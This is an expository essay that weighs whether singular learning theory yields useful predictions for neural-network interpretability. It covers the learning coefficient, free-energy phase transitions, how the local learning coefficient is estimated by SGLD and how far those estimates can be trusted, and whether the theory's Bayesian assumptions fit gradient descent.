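# Whether singular learning theory makes useful predictions for deep learning interpretability

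## What does singular learning theory say about a trained network, and what would count as a useful prediction?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe founded it around the turn of the century and, with collaborators, worked it out for models such as normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and small neural networks. Since 2023, some researchers have applied quantities from the theory to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They hope to find out from the shape of the loss near a trained network's parameters which computations the network has learned and when it learned them.

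A neural network computes a function that depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights (w for short). Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. For a network that assigns probabilities to outputs, the usual loss on n training examples is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w),

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole distribution from which the examples came, and it is the geometry of L(w) that matters for the theorems of SLT.

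Ordinary training ends with one setting of w. A Bayesian keeps a probability distribution over all settings, the posterior, which has the form

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)).

Here φ(w) is the prior, the distribution over parameters before seeing any data. Because n multiplies the loss in the exponent, a small difference in loss between two parameter settings matters far more with a million examples than with a hundred.

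### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which no two parameter settings give the same distribution and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures, to second order, how much the predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. When both conditions hold, the posterior on a large dataset is approximately Gaussian around the best parameter setting, and many standard statistical results follow. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

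Neural networks violate the regularity assumptions of classical statistics. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) showed that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector, so the degeneracy is not limited to a few points that training might avoid.

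Scaling symmetries of this sort exist throughout every ReLU network, so they cannot distinguish one trained network from another. The more interesting redundancy depends on what the network has learned. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) gives the example of a dead neuron, whose input never rises above the threshold for firing. Its outgoing weights can take any value without effect. A solution that leaves the neuron unused can therefore vary in directions that don't change the loss, and a solution that uses the neuron lacks these directions. The geometry of the loss thus reflects something about the network's computation. Most of what proponents expect from SLT in interpretability generalizes this example.

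Degeneracy also matters when approximating the posterior. A common shortcut, the Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian to the curvature at the best parameter setting. Murfet and colleagues applied it to the final layers of small ReLU networks with three inputs and compared it with a sampler that makes no Gaussian assumption. The Laplace approximations produced generalization errors at least ten times as large as those of the other schemes.

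### The learning coefficient

In place of curvature SLT uses a rate. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε falls, V(ε) falls too, and the question is how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*), as the exponent in the law

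V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m = 1 the law is simply V(ε) ∝ ε^λ. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that many settings around w* do almost as well as w* itself. There is a reading in bits as well: each time one halves an already small tolerance, it takes about λ further bits to specify a setting that meets it.

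Three small cases show how this works. Write K for the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum.

In a regular model with d parameters, K near the minimum is a sum of squares, c₁w₁² + … + c_d w_d². The settings with K < ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths √(ε/c_i). Its volume is proportional to the product of these d lengths, so V(ε) ∝ ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The curvatures c_i affect only the constant of proportionality.

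Now let K(u,v) = (u+v)². K is smallest along the line u = −v, and the region K < ε is a strip around that line. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, and its length within a fixed neighbourhood hardly depends on ε, so λ = 1/2. The model has two parameters, but only their sum affects the loss. More generally, Murfet and colleagues show that if the loss looks locally like a sum of d′ squares, λ is d′/2, half the number of directions that change the predictions.

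The third case is K(w) = w⁴, with one parameter and a single minimum at zero. No direction is free, but K < ε means |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, half the value for w². At ε = 10⁻⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero under the quartic loss, but only within 0.01 under the quadratic loss. At ε = 10⁻⁸, these distances are 0.01 and 0.0001. Their ratio grows from 10 to 100 as ε shrinks, so the difference must be described by an exponent rather than a constant factor.

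λ also differs from ordinary curvature. At their minimum, w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is the same for both, but λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶. The losses w² and 100w² have very different second derivatives but the same λ of 1/2. Discussion of "flat" and "sharp" minima often doesn't distinguish the two properties.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives rules for combining the coefficients of separate groups of parameters. If two groups' contributions to K add, their coefficients add. If the contributions multiply, the smaller coefficient is the coefficient of the whole. Hence w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, but w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. The multiplicity m counts ties for the smallest coefficient. For example, w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 with m = 2, so its volume shrinks like √ε times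 −log ε.

A network's loss rarely has such a convenient form. Watanabe gets around this by using Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. It guarantees new coordinates u in which K becomes, up to a positive factor, a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) … u_d^(2k_d), while the change of coordinates multiplies the volume element by |u₁^(h₁) … u_d^(h_d)|, again up to a positive factor. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) applies this method to a neural network model with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of the four sets of new coordinates, K becomes a²b⁴ times a positive factor, with a volume factor of |ab²|. The ratio for a is (1+1)/2 = 1 and the ratio for b is (2+1)/4 = 3/4. The other three sets give no lower ratio, so λ = 3/4, compared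 with 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

Such calculations are hard, and they run out quickly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026)

 reports exact coefficients for reduced-rank regression and for deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers with no nonlinearity between them. For three-layer networks with nonlinear neurons it derives upper bounds. Nobody can calculate λ for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and researchers estimate it instead by sampling parameters near the trained ones with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise.

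The LLC, λ, measures how precisely a particular model must set its parameters to implement a function, so a simple function can have a higher λ than a complex one. Lau and colleagues give an example. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the true function, the best setting is w = 1, the squared error near it grows like (1 − w)², and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, the best setting is w = 0, the squared error near it grows like w¹⁶, and λ is only 1/16, even though a random table is more complex than the identity. Lau and colleagues think the example is contrived, because a network's weights act more like source code than like a dial between two functions, but they leave it as a conjecture that a lower λ corresponds to a simpler function in neural networks.

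### How the posterior chooses between solutions

The learning coefficient matters to a Bayesian because it enters the free energy. For a region of parameter space this is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

with the integral taken over the region, and a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. The central theorem of SLT, in the form that Watanabe gives for the whole parameter space, is

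F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n,

where w₀ is an optimal parameter setting and R_n is a random term that does not grow with n. Lau and colleagues use the same expansion for a small ball around a local minimum w*, with λ(w*) in place of λ.

The term λ log n comes from the volume law. Inside the integral, the factor exp(−nK) is close to one where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n L_n(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this product is n L_n(w*) + λ log n. For a regular model, λ = d/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models. Murfet and colleagues point out that this criterion would rule out almost any deep network because d is so large, but that applying it to networks is a mathematical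 error, because networks are not regular and their λ may be far below d/2.

Suppose that training data admit two solutions. Solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but its learning coefficient is 10 where that of B is 50. Leaving out the smaller terms,

F_A − F_B = 0.01 n − 40 log n.

With 10,000 examples this is 100 − 368 = −268, so A holds more of the posterior than B by a factor of about e^268. With 100,000 examples it is 1,000 − 461 = 539, and B holds more by a factor of about e^539. The two are level where n = 4,000 log n, at about 43,000 examples. The changeover is abrupt, with A still ahead by a factor of about e^24 at 40,000 examples and B ahead by about e^21 at 45,000. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition, and the SLT literature has adopted the term.

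The direction of the jump is much more robust than its location. Lowering the coefficient of B from 50 to 40 moves the crossing from 43,000 examples to about 31,000, and a difference of 10 between the neglected terms of A and B would shift it by roughly 1,100. But no such change makes the posterior on large datasets move from B to A as the data grow. If a Bayesian learner changes solution because it has seen more data, it moves to one with lower loss and higher λ.

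When two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels and the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, λ. With coefficients of 10 and 12 and 10,000 examples, the solution with the lower coefficient holds about 10,000² = 10⁸ times as much of the posterior. *Patterning* (2026), a paper from within the programme, gives as one of its two reasons for needing SLT that λ determines which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. This is the attractive part of the theory for interpretability, because two networks can match each other on the training data and compute their answers differently.

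The coefficient also affects how well a model generalizes. Murfet and colleagues cite Watanabe's result that, if the model can represent the true distribution, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data from that distribution is λ/n to leading order. Error here means the prediction's divergence from the true distribution. The formula applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, and the error of a single trained network has a different constant, generally a larger one.

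These results concern limits and Bayesian learners. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the theory as inherently asymptotic. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who has led much of the work applying the theory to deep learning, conceded to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian phase transitions to training by stochastic gradient descent.

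### What interpretability researchers already measure

Most networks in this literature are small transformers trained on text. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every earlier token and moves information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position, where later components can use it.

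A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) holds that explaining a behaviour by a circuit requires naming the components, the variables each one computes and the interventions that confirm this. The standard example involves induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, then at the next "Harry" an induction head finds the earlier "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the preceding token at each position. Researchers know this circuit well, so they use it to test new methods.

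*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the main tools developed. Probing, which flourished between 2016 and 2019, fits a simple model to a network's activations to see whether a variable, such as a word's grammatical role, can be read from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers use ablation and patching to test whether it does. In ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with an average, and measure how much the prediction worsens. In patching, they insert a component's output on one input into a run on another to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

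Another difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this by re-expressing a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Barez and colleagues report that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

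All of these methods work on activations, whereas SLT measurements work on the weights. Researchers perturb the parameters around their trained values, measure how the loss changes, and infer something about structure from the result. A refined LLC restricts this to one attention head or one kind of text. A susceptibility measures how the posterior average of some quantity, such as the loss attributed to one head, shifts when the data distribution changes slightly.

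### How the theory came into interpretability

Watanabe collected his results in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, but deep learning researchers took little notice of it for a decade. Murfet and colleagues wrote their paper to invite those researchers to take an interest in Watanabe's work. The paper went online in 2020 and appeared in a journal in 2022, and most later work cites it under Susan Wei's name. It listed as future work the further theory needed to make SLT directly applicable to deep learning in practice.

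Timaeus, a research organization that works on SLT for AI safety, was founded in October 2023. By its own account, it began with four people and a budget of $145,000, and had eight people and around $2.5 million in funding for 2025. Lau and colleagues, several of them at Timaeus, developed the estimator that made it possible to measure the LLC in networks of practical size. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, researchers have since applied the LLC and related susceptibility methods to open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a reward model with 9 billion.

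Timaeus's agenda rests on the proposal that patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training selects the algorithms inside the finished network. If this is right, researchers can try to infer the algorithm from the measured geometry. In the most ambitious case, Timaeus expects to read control flow, recursion, variable binding and error correction directly from the geometry of the loss. Hoogland also hopes for "patterning", which means choosing changes to the training data to produce a desired internal structure. In the nearer term, Timaeus planned projects with the UK's AI Security Institute, including one to distinguish test scores that come from memorized answers from scores that reflect real generalization.

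In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus also claimed that a series of papers had "verified basic predictions of SLT": that networks learn in stages, that the stages correspond to structures in the data, and that changes in local geometry reveal them. It added that this did not yet establish that the methods would scale to the largest models or improve safety. That caveat is fair, but the claim of verification needs as much care. Networks might learn in stages for many reasons, and people outside SLT had independently reported stagewise learning. These findings support SLT only to the extent that SLT implies them and rival theories do not.

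### Three tests of a useful prediction

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce. For SLT, it helps to ask three separate questions, because a result can do well on one and badly on another.

A useful prediction fixes the result before the measurement, ideally as a number. Theorists have calculated λ for deep linear networks, so an estimator can be checked against the known value. There is no such value for transformers, but the theory can still predict the direction of a change. In the example of A and B above, a Bayesian learner that moves to a lower loss as its data grow must move to a higher λ. A fall in λ at such a transition would count against the explanation or against the estimate, which is why the estimator's reliability matters so much. It is a much weaker test to plot an estimated LLC over training, find a bend, and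 then look for something in the network that could account for it. That may be a fruitful way to explore, but it doesn't test a prediction of SLT, because almost any curve could have been explained this way.

One test of usefulness is whether the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) changes when independently known structure in the network changes. The LLC could pass this test even if the Bayesian theory behind it turned out to be wrong for gradient descent, just as thermometers were useful before anyone had a theory of heat. The structure has to be established separately, either by ablation and patching of a known circuit or by using a task whose solution the experimenters built in. The estimate also has to stay stable when the structure does. If changing only the scale of the weights moves the estimate as much as the formation of an induction circuit does, the estimate does not identify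 the circuit.

A useful prediction should provide information that methods requiring less computation do not. Lau and colleagues estimate that each sample used to estimate an LLC takes roughly as much computation as one training step. Timaeus reports that a few hundred samples over a handful of independent runs often give consistent values, even in large models. This sampling must be repeated for each checkpoint and, with refined LLCs, for each head. By contrast, the training loss is already computed during training, a probe needs only stored activations and a small classifier, and an ablation needs a few passes through the network. In principle, λ carries information that none of these contain, just as it distinguishes w⁴ from w⁶ even though their Hessians at zero are the same. Experiments must determine whether trained networks differ in this way by enough for a noisy estimate to detect.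 An LLC curve that bends only where the loss curve already bends may track real structure but not justify the extra computation.

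## How is the learning coefficient estimated, and can the estimates be trusted?

Almost everything SLT offers interpretability in practice depends on an estimate of λ. Most of the literature uses Lau and colleagues' estimator, which starts from the free energy expansion. Subtracting n L_n(w*) from the free energy of a small ball around the trained parameters w*, then dividing by log n, gives λ to leading order. Nobody can compute that free energy for a network with millions of parameters, so the estimator replaces it with an average of the loss over sampled parameter settings.

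### From free energy to an average loss

A hard boundary around w* is awkward for a sampler, so Lau and colleagues use a penalty on distance. The samples should follow the localized posterior

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the distribution favours low loss. Watanabe had shown that at β = 1/log n the posterior average of n L_n matches the free energy in its leading terms. This gives the estimator

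λ̂ = nβ [average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

With n = 1,000,000 examples, log n is 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the sampled parameters' average loss is 0.001 higher than the trained parameters' loss, the estimate is about 72. An error of 0.0001 in either loss would shift the estimate by about 7.

The volume law explains why this works. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, then under the posterior (ignoring the penalty) the excess loss K has a density proportional to K^(λ−1) exp(−nβK). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. With λ = 72 and a million examples, the mean is about 0.001, so typical samples lie about that far above the minimum loss. The volume law holds in the limit ε → 0 and may or may not apply at that height.

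### The sampler and its settings

SGLD produces the samples. Writing η for the step size and m for the number of examples in a random minibatch, each step adds to the parameters

(η/2) [ (nβ/m) Σ ∇ log p(y_i | x_i, w) + γ (w* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η.

The chain of samples begins at w*. The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss on the minibatch, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise pushes them in every direction. Noise along a direction that does not affect the predictions moves the parameters without changing the loss. Along a constrained direction, the loss rises until the gradient balances the noise. The loss is averaged over the chain after discarding the early part, called the burn-in.

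Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical error inflates the estimate or sends the chain to infinity. As a diagnostic they compute, on perhaps one step in twenty, the probability that a standard sampler with an error check would accept the step, and they aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. (Their appendix tells the reader to raise the step size when acceptance is too low. This must be a slip, since by their own account low acceptance is a sign of numerical error.)

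The chain must also run until the loss stops rising. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate may be far too low. Similar estimates from several short chains don't show that the chains ran long enough, because chains that have all barely moved will also give similar estimates.

The effect of γ is easiest to see in a single direction where the loss is ½cx². There the localized posterior has variance 1/(nβc + γ), and the direction contributes

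½ · nβc / (nβc + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to the correct value of 1/2 when nβc is much larger than γ, and close to zero when it is much smaller. So γ acts as a threshold on curvature, below which the estimator treats a constrained direction as free. With a million examples and c = 0.0001, the direction contributes 0.44 at γ = 1 but only 0.03 at γ = 100. A very small γ has its own cost, as the chain may then wander off to another region of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 for chains that misbehave, though they used 100 in some of their own experiments.

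*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler settings on one trained model, and the estimated LLC changed with them. At each of several step sizes, it found a log-linear relation between γ and the estimate. The paper also warns that too small a step can freeze the chain and give an LLC near zero.

The inverse temperature β determines how far above the minimum the chain settles. The value 1/log n comes from the theorem, but practice varies. For a small transformer, Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log 100, although they had trained the model on about five million sequences. Their settings for five kinds of network differ widely:

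| Network | Step size | γ | Length of each chain | Exact λ known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10,000 | yes |
| Deep linear, about 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 | yes |
| ResNet18 (image classifier) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 2,500 to 3,000 | no |
| ReLU network on handwritten digits, 1.9 million | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 400 | no |
| Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million | 10⁻³ | 100 | 200 | no |

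The longest chains were run on the networks whose true learning coefficient was known. The runs on the last two networks combined short chains with a strong penalty, and both of these choices lower the estimate.

Minibatches also add noise. Noise in the measured loss largely averages out over a chain, but noise in the gradient is a bigger problem because it adds random movement to the parameters that the localized posterior does not account for. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) note that replacing full gradients with minibatch gradients loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

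### Negative estimates and checkpoints on a slope

An estimate of the learning coefficient can be negative, even though the true value never is. This happens whenever the sampled parameters have a lower average loss than w*, either because the chain moved into a region of lower loss or because w* was never a minimum, as is usual for a checkpoint in the middle of training.

In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) works out the simplest case, a linear loss with gradient g. The samples then centre on a point downhill from w*, and the estimator returns −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With a million examples and γ = 100, a gradient of length 0.001 gives −52. Real losses eventually curve upwards, which limits the effect, but a slope can still cancel much of the true coefficient while leaving the estimate positive, so that the error goes unnoticed. In their ResNet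 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and divergent chains by hand. They say that these were rare and affected only the width of the error bars.

Cai's remedy estimates λ from the spread of the sampled losses. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ. Imai proposed this method in 2019, and it needs no reference loss at w*. But minibatch noise, which mostly cancels in an average, adds directly to a variance. Cai therefore evaluates the loss on several fresh minibatches at each retained parameter setting, measures how much these values vary, and subtracts the noise's contribution from the total variance.

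In five training runs of small networks on handwritten digits, the correction changed the direction of the result. The uncorrected variance fell in every run between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The corrected variance fell until mid-training and then rose. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Cai repeated the analysis at four localization strengths and found the early drop and late rise in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and strength.

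The correction doesn't remove the effect of a slope, which now raises the estimate, so the late rise doesn't necessarily mean that more directions became constrained. The correction also doesn't fix a chain that samples the wrong distribution. The noise figure applies only to the variance-based estimate. Most published LLC curves use the average loss instead, which makes them vulnerable mainly to errors in the reference loss.

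### Checks against known coefficients

Deep linear networks are the main test case, because their loss is highly degenerate and Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. Furman and Lau generated several hundred such networks at random. The smallest had about a thousand parameters, in layers 5 to 50 units wide, and the largest had about 100 million, in up to 40 hidden layers of up to 3,000 units. They lowered the rank of each weight matrix with probability one half, so that the networks differed in degeneracy as well as size. The estimates tracked the theoretical values up to the largest size. This was still true when Furman and Lau first trained a network by gradient descent and estimated the coefficient at the parameters it reached, which is closer to how people use the method.

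This is good evidence that the procedure can work at scale, which the theory did not guarantee. However, Furman and Lau tuned the sampler separately for each network size, and some chains diverged. The largest size has only 54 recorded runs, compared with about 100 for most others. Also, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the global minima, whereas the estimator measured the coefficient at one randomly chosen minimum. Furman and Lau expect the two values to be close but are not certain.

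A larger problem may be that Furman and Lau computed the labels from the true network without adding noise. At w*, the error on every example is therefore zero, and so is every minibatch gradient. A language model never predicts text perfectly, so its minibatch gradients remain noisy even at its best parameters. These experiments were therefore an easy test of the part of the method that has the least theoretical support.

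The comparison with full-gradient sampling has the same limitation. Furman and Lau compared SGLD, using minibatches of 32, with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which computes each gradient on all the data and rejects some steps to correct for numerical error. They tested both on a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty neurons, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates agreed almost exactly at every size, so minibatches did little harm there, and SGLD needed far less computation on large datasets. However, nobody knows this network's true coefficient, and any error in the formula itself would affect both samplers' estimates.

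Furman and Lau also tested whether their estimate respects the scaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Like the true λ, it stayed the same as the scaling constant ranged over eight orders of magnitude. To get this result, they adjusted each layer's step size by hand, using the known scaling constant. The test shows that a well-adjusted sampler respects the symmetry, but in ordinary use nobody knows the right adjustment, and the sampler has to learn it.

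*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains why theory gives little reassurance about the estimates. The standard proofs that SGLD converges limit how fast the gradient can grow away from the minimum. A linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N in its weights, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than the proofs allow. Earlier results show that simple Langevin sampling diverges under such growth, because a step from far out overshoots to somewhere even further out. People still obtain good local estimates, which Hitchcock and Hoogland regard as an unexplained empirical fact.

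They then built a benchmark from deep linear networks and compared five samplers on models of up to about 100 million parameters. The benchmark improves on the earlier check by adding noise to the labels and by generating parameters with different known coefficients within one architecture. Using one architecture matters because, across networks that range from a thousand to 100 million parameters, an estimator could appear accurate just because its estimates rise with network size. The most accurate sampler was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

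*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) chose its sampler settings by matching the known learning coefficients of a deep linear network, and also found that preconditioned SGLD worked better than plain SGLD. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used preconditioned SGLD to measure susceptibilities in Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters.

### How far exact results reach

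Mathematicians are slowly working out exact values of λ for more models. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any two-parameter model whose loss behaves locally like a polynomial. They propose using it to generate test cases for samplers. Even with so few parameters, the cases are not trivial. In networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, they found that λ can fall as layers are added.

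Aoyagi has derived the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and ReLU activations, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* bounds it for smooth activations such as swish, which resembles ReLU. The bound uses a limit that rises with each unused hidden unit. It counts how many terms of the activation's power series, starting from the lowest degree, can be included before their degrees add up to more than that limit. The upper bound on 2λ is this count plus a contribution from the units in use. Consider a network with one input, one output and seven hidden swish units, when the true function is zero. The limit is 7, and the series for swish has terms of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The first three degrees add up to exactly 7, so λ is at most 3/2 at the all-zero setting. A regular model with the same 14 weights would have λ = 7. The bound equals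 the known exact values when there is a single input, but with two or more it is sometimes too high, so it can expose an overestimate but can't confirm that an estimate is right.

The result that comes closest to a transformer covers one part of an attention head. A head scores pairs of tokens with two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, and only their product affects the scores. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible k × k matrix can therefore be undone in the key matrix, so the weights can change in k² directions without changing the scores. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, derive λ = (2dk − k²)/2 for matrices of size d × k when both have full rank. With d = 512 and k = 64 this is 30,720, only 6% below half the number of parameters. The derivation assumes that the rest of the network is frozen, that a "teacher" of the same form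 generates the labels, and that every change in the product has a visible effect on attention. The last assumption depends on the data, and the user has to verify it.

The exact learning coefficient is not known for a complete transformer, for a convolutional network such as ResNet18, or for deep nonlinear networks in general. Lau and colleagues say they cannot calibrate their ResNet estimates. Furman and Lau conclude that the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain an open question until there is substantial new mathematics.

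### A check by compression

When the true value of λ is unknown, researchers can check estimates of it against another measurement that should depend on λ. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used compression for this check in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Suppose a sender transmits a dataset by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. If many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well, the sender can describe the parameters coarsely and save bits. The paper proves that some code exceeds the ideal length by λ log n to leading order, where n is the number of examples, provided that the model can represent the true distribution and the examples are independent. For λ = 72 and a million examples, the excess is about 1,400 bits.

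They then compressed checkpoints of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The methods included quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. They measured how much each checkpoint could be compressed before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Checkpoints with larger LLC estimates tended to be less compressible. For quantization, this relation was linear over a large part of training.

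This is the best evidence so far that LLC estimates on large language models are not just artefacts of the sampler, since rounding weights involves no Langevin chain and no choice of γ. It is less specific as evidence for λ, because rounding the weights and adding noise to them are both perturbations, and any sound measure of how well a network withstands perturbation should correlate with both, including measures based on ordinary curvature. Two quantities that both drift during a training run will also correlate to some degree across its checkpoints for that reason alone. Finally, because a straight line can have any slope and intercept, the fit would be equally good if every estimate were half of the true λ.

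### Absolute values and orderings

This matters because some uses of λ depend on its actual value. In the earlier example, the solution with a coefficient of 50 overtook the one with a coefficient of 10 in the posterior at about 43,000 examples. If the true coefficients were twice as large, 100 and 20, the switch would happen at about 91,000. With an estimator that was wrong by a constant factor, we could still identify which of two solutions with equal losses has more posterior probability, but we could not predict the number of examples at which the switch occurs.

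There is little reason to trust the absolute values of the estimates outside linear networks, because they vary with γ and the step size, and no theorem or known case establishes which settings are correct for a transformer. The estimates are often repeatable, however. Lau and colleagues trained their small transformer ten times and got very similar estimates, all a small fraction of its parameter count of 3.4 million. But this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since sampling chains that stop too early in the same way each time would also give stable results.

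There is better evidence for using LLC estimates to rank networks. Lau and colleagues advise comparing networks that share a context, with the sampler settings fixed. In ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero and could not distinguish the runs. They also predicted beforehand that Entropy-SGD would find solutions with a lower LLC than ordinary gradient descent does, because it is designed to seek regions of low free energy. Its solutions did have lower estimates over 80 training runs on handwritten digits, although the optimizer minimizes nearly the same localized quantity that the estimator measures.

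Using the same settings for both networks does not guarantee a correct ordering. Suppose network A has 100 constrained directions of curvature 0.0001, network B has 60 of curvature 1, and neither has any others. The true coefficients are 50 and 30. With a million examples and γ = 1 for both networks, the formula given earlier produces estimates of 44 and 30. With γ = 100 for both, the estimates are 3 and 30, which reverses the order. Curvature changes throughout training, so the order could also reverse between two checkpoints of one model. An ordering deserves more trust if it holds across a range of penalties and step sizes, as Cai's trough did in 19 of 20 cases. A single curve at a single γ does not test this.

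## Do the theory's Bayesian and infinite-data assumptions hold for networks trained in practice?

Even if we could estimate λ perfectly, we would not know whether it matters for the networks people train. The free energy theorem describes a Bayesian learner in the limit of unlimited data. In practice, people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single parameter setting using small batches of examples, and they stop after a finite number of steps. Critics and proponents of SLT agree that these procedures differ, but disagree about which differences matter. Some proponents worry more about the Bayesian assumption than the critics do.

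### Gradient descent as a sampler

An SGD step is a step down the true gradient plus an error, because one batch stands in for the whole dataset. Suppose this error were Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. SGD would then be a Langevin process much like SGLD, and in the long run it would visit each setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−(2B/ησ²) L(w)),

where B is the batch size, η the learning rate and σ² the variance of one example's gradient in each parameter. This looks like a posterior with a flat prior, with 2B/ησ² in place of the number of examples n. *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023), a forum post that restates SLT in discrete terms, takes this as the bridge between training and Bayes' rule.

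Experiments also support the Bayesian assumption. In 2021 Chris Mingard, Ard Louis, Joar Skalse and a colleague found that how often SGD arrives at a given function over many training runs correlates strongly with the probability that Bayes' rule gives that function. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse describes training as roughly equivalent to drawing parameters at random, not too far from the origin, until some fit the training data, which is why he doesn't object to the theory's Bayesian assumption.

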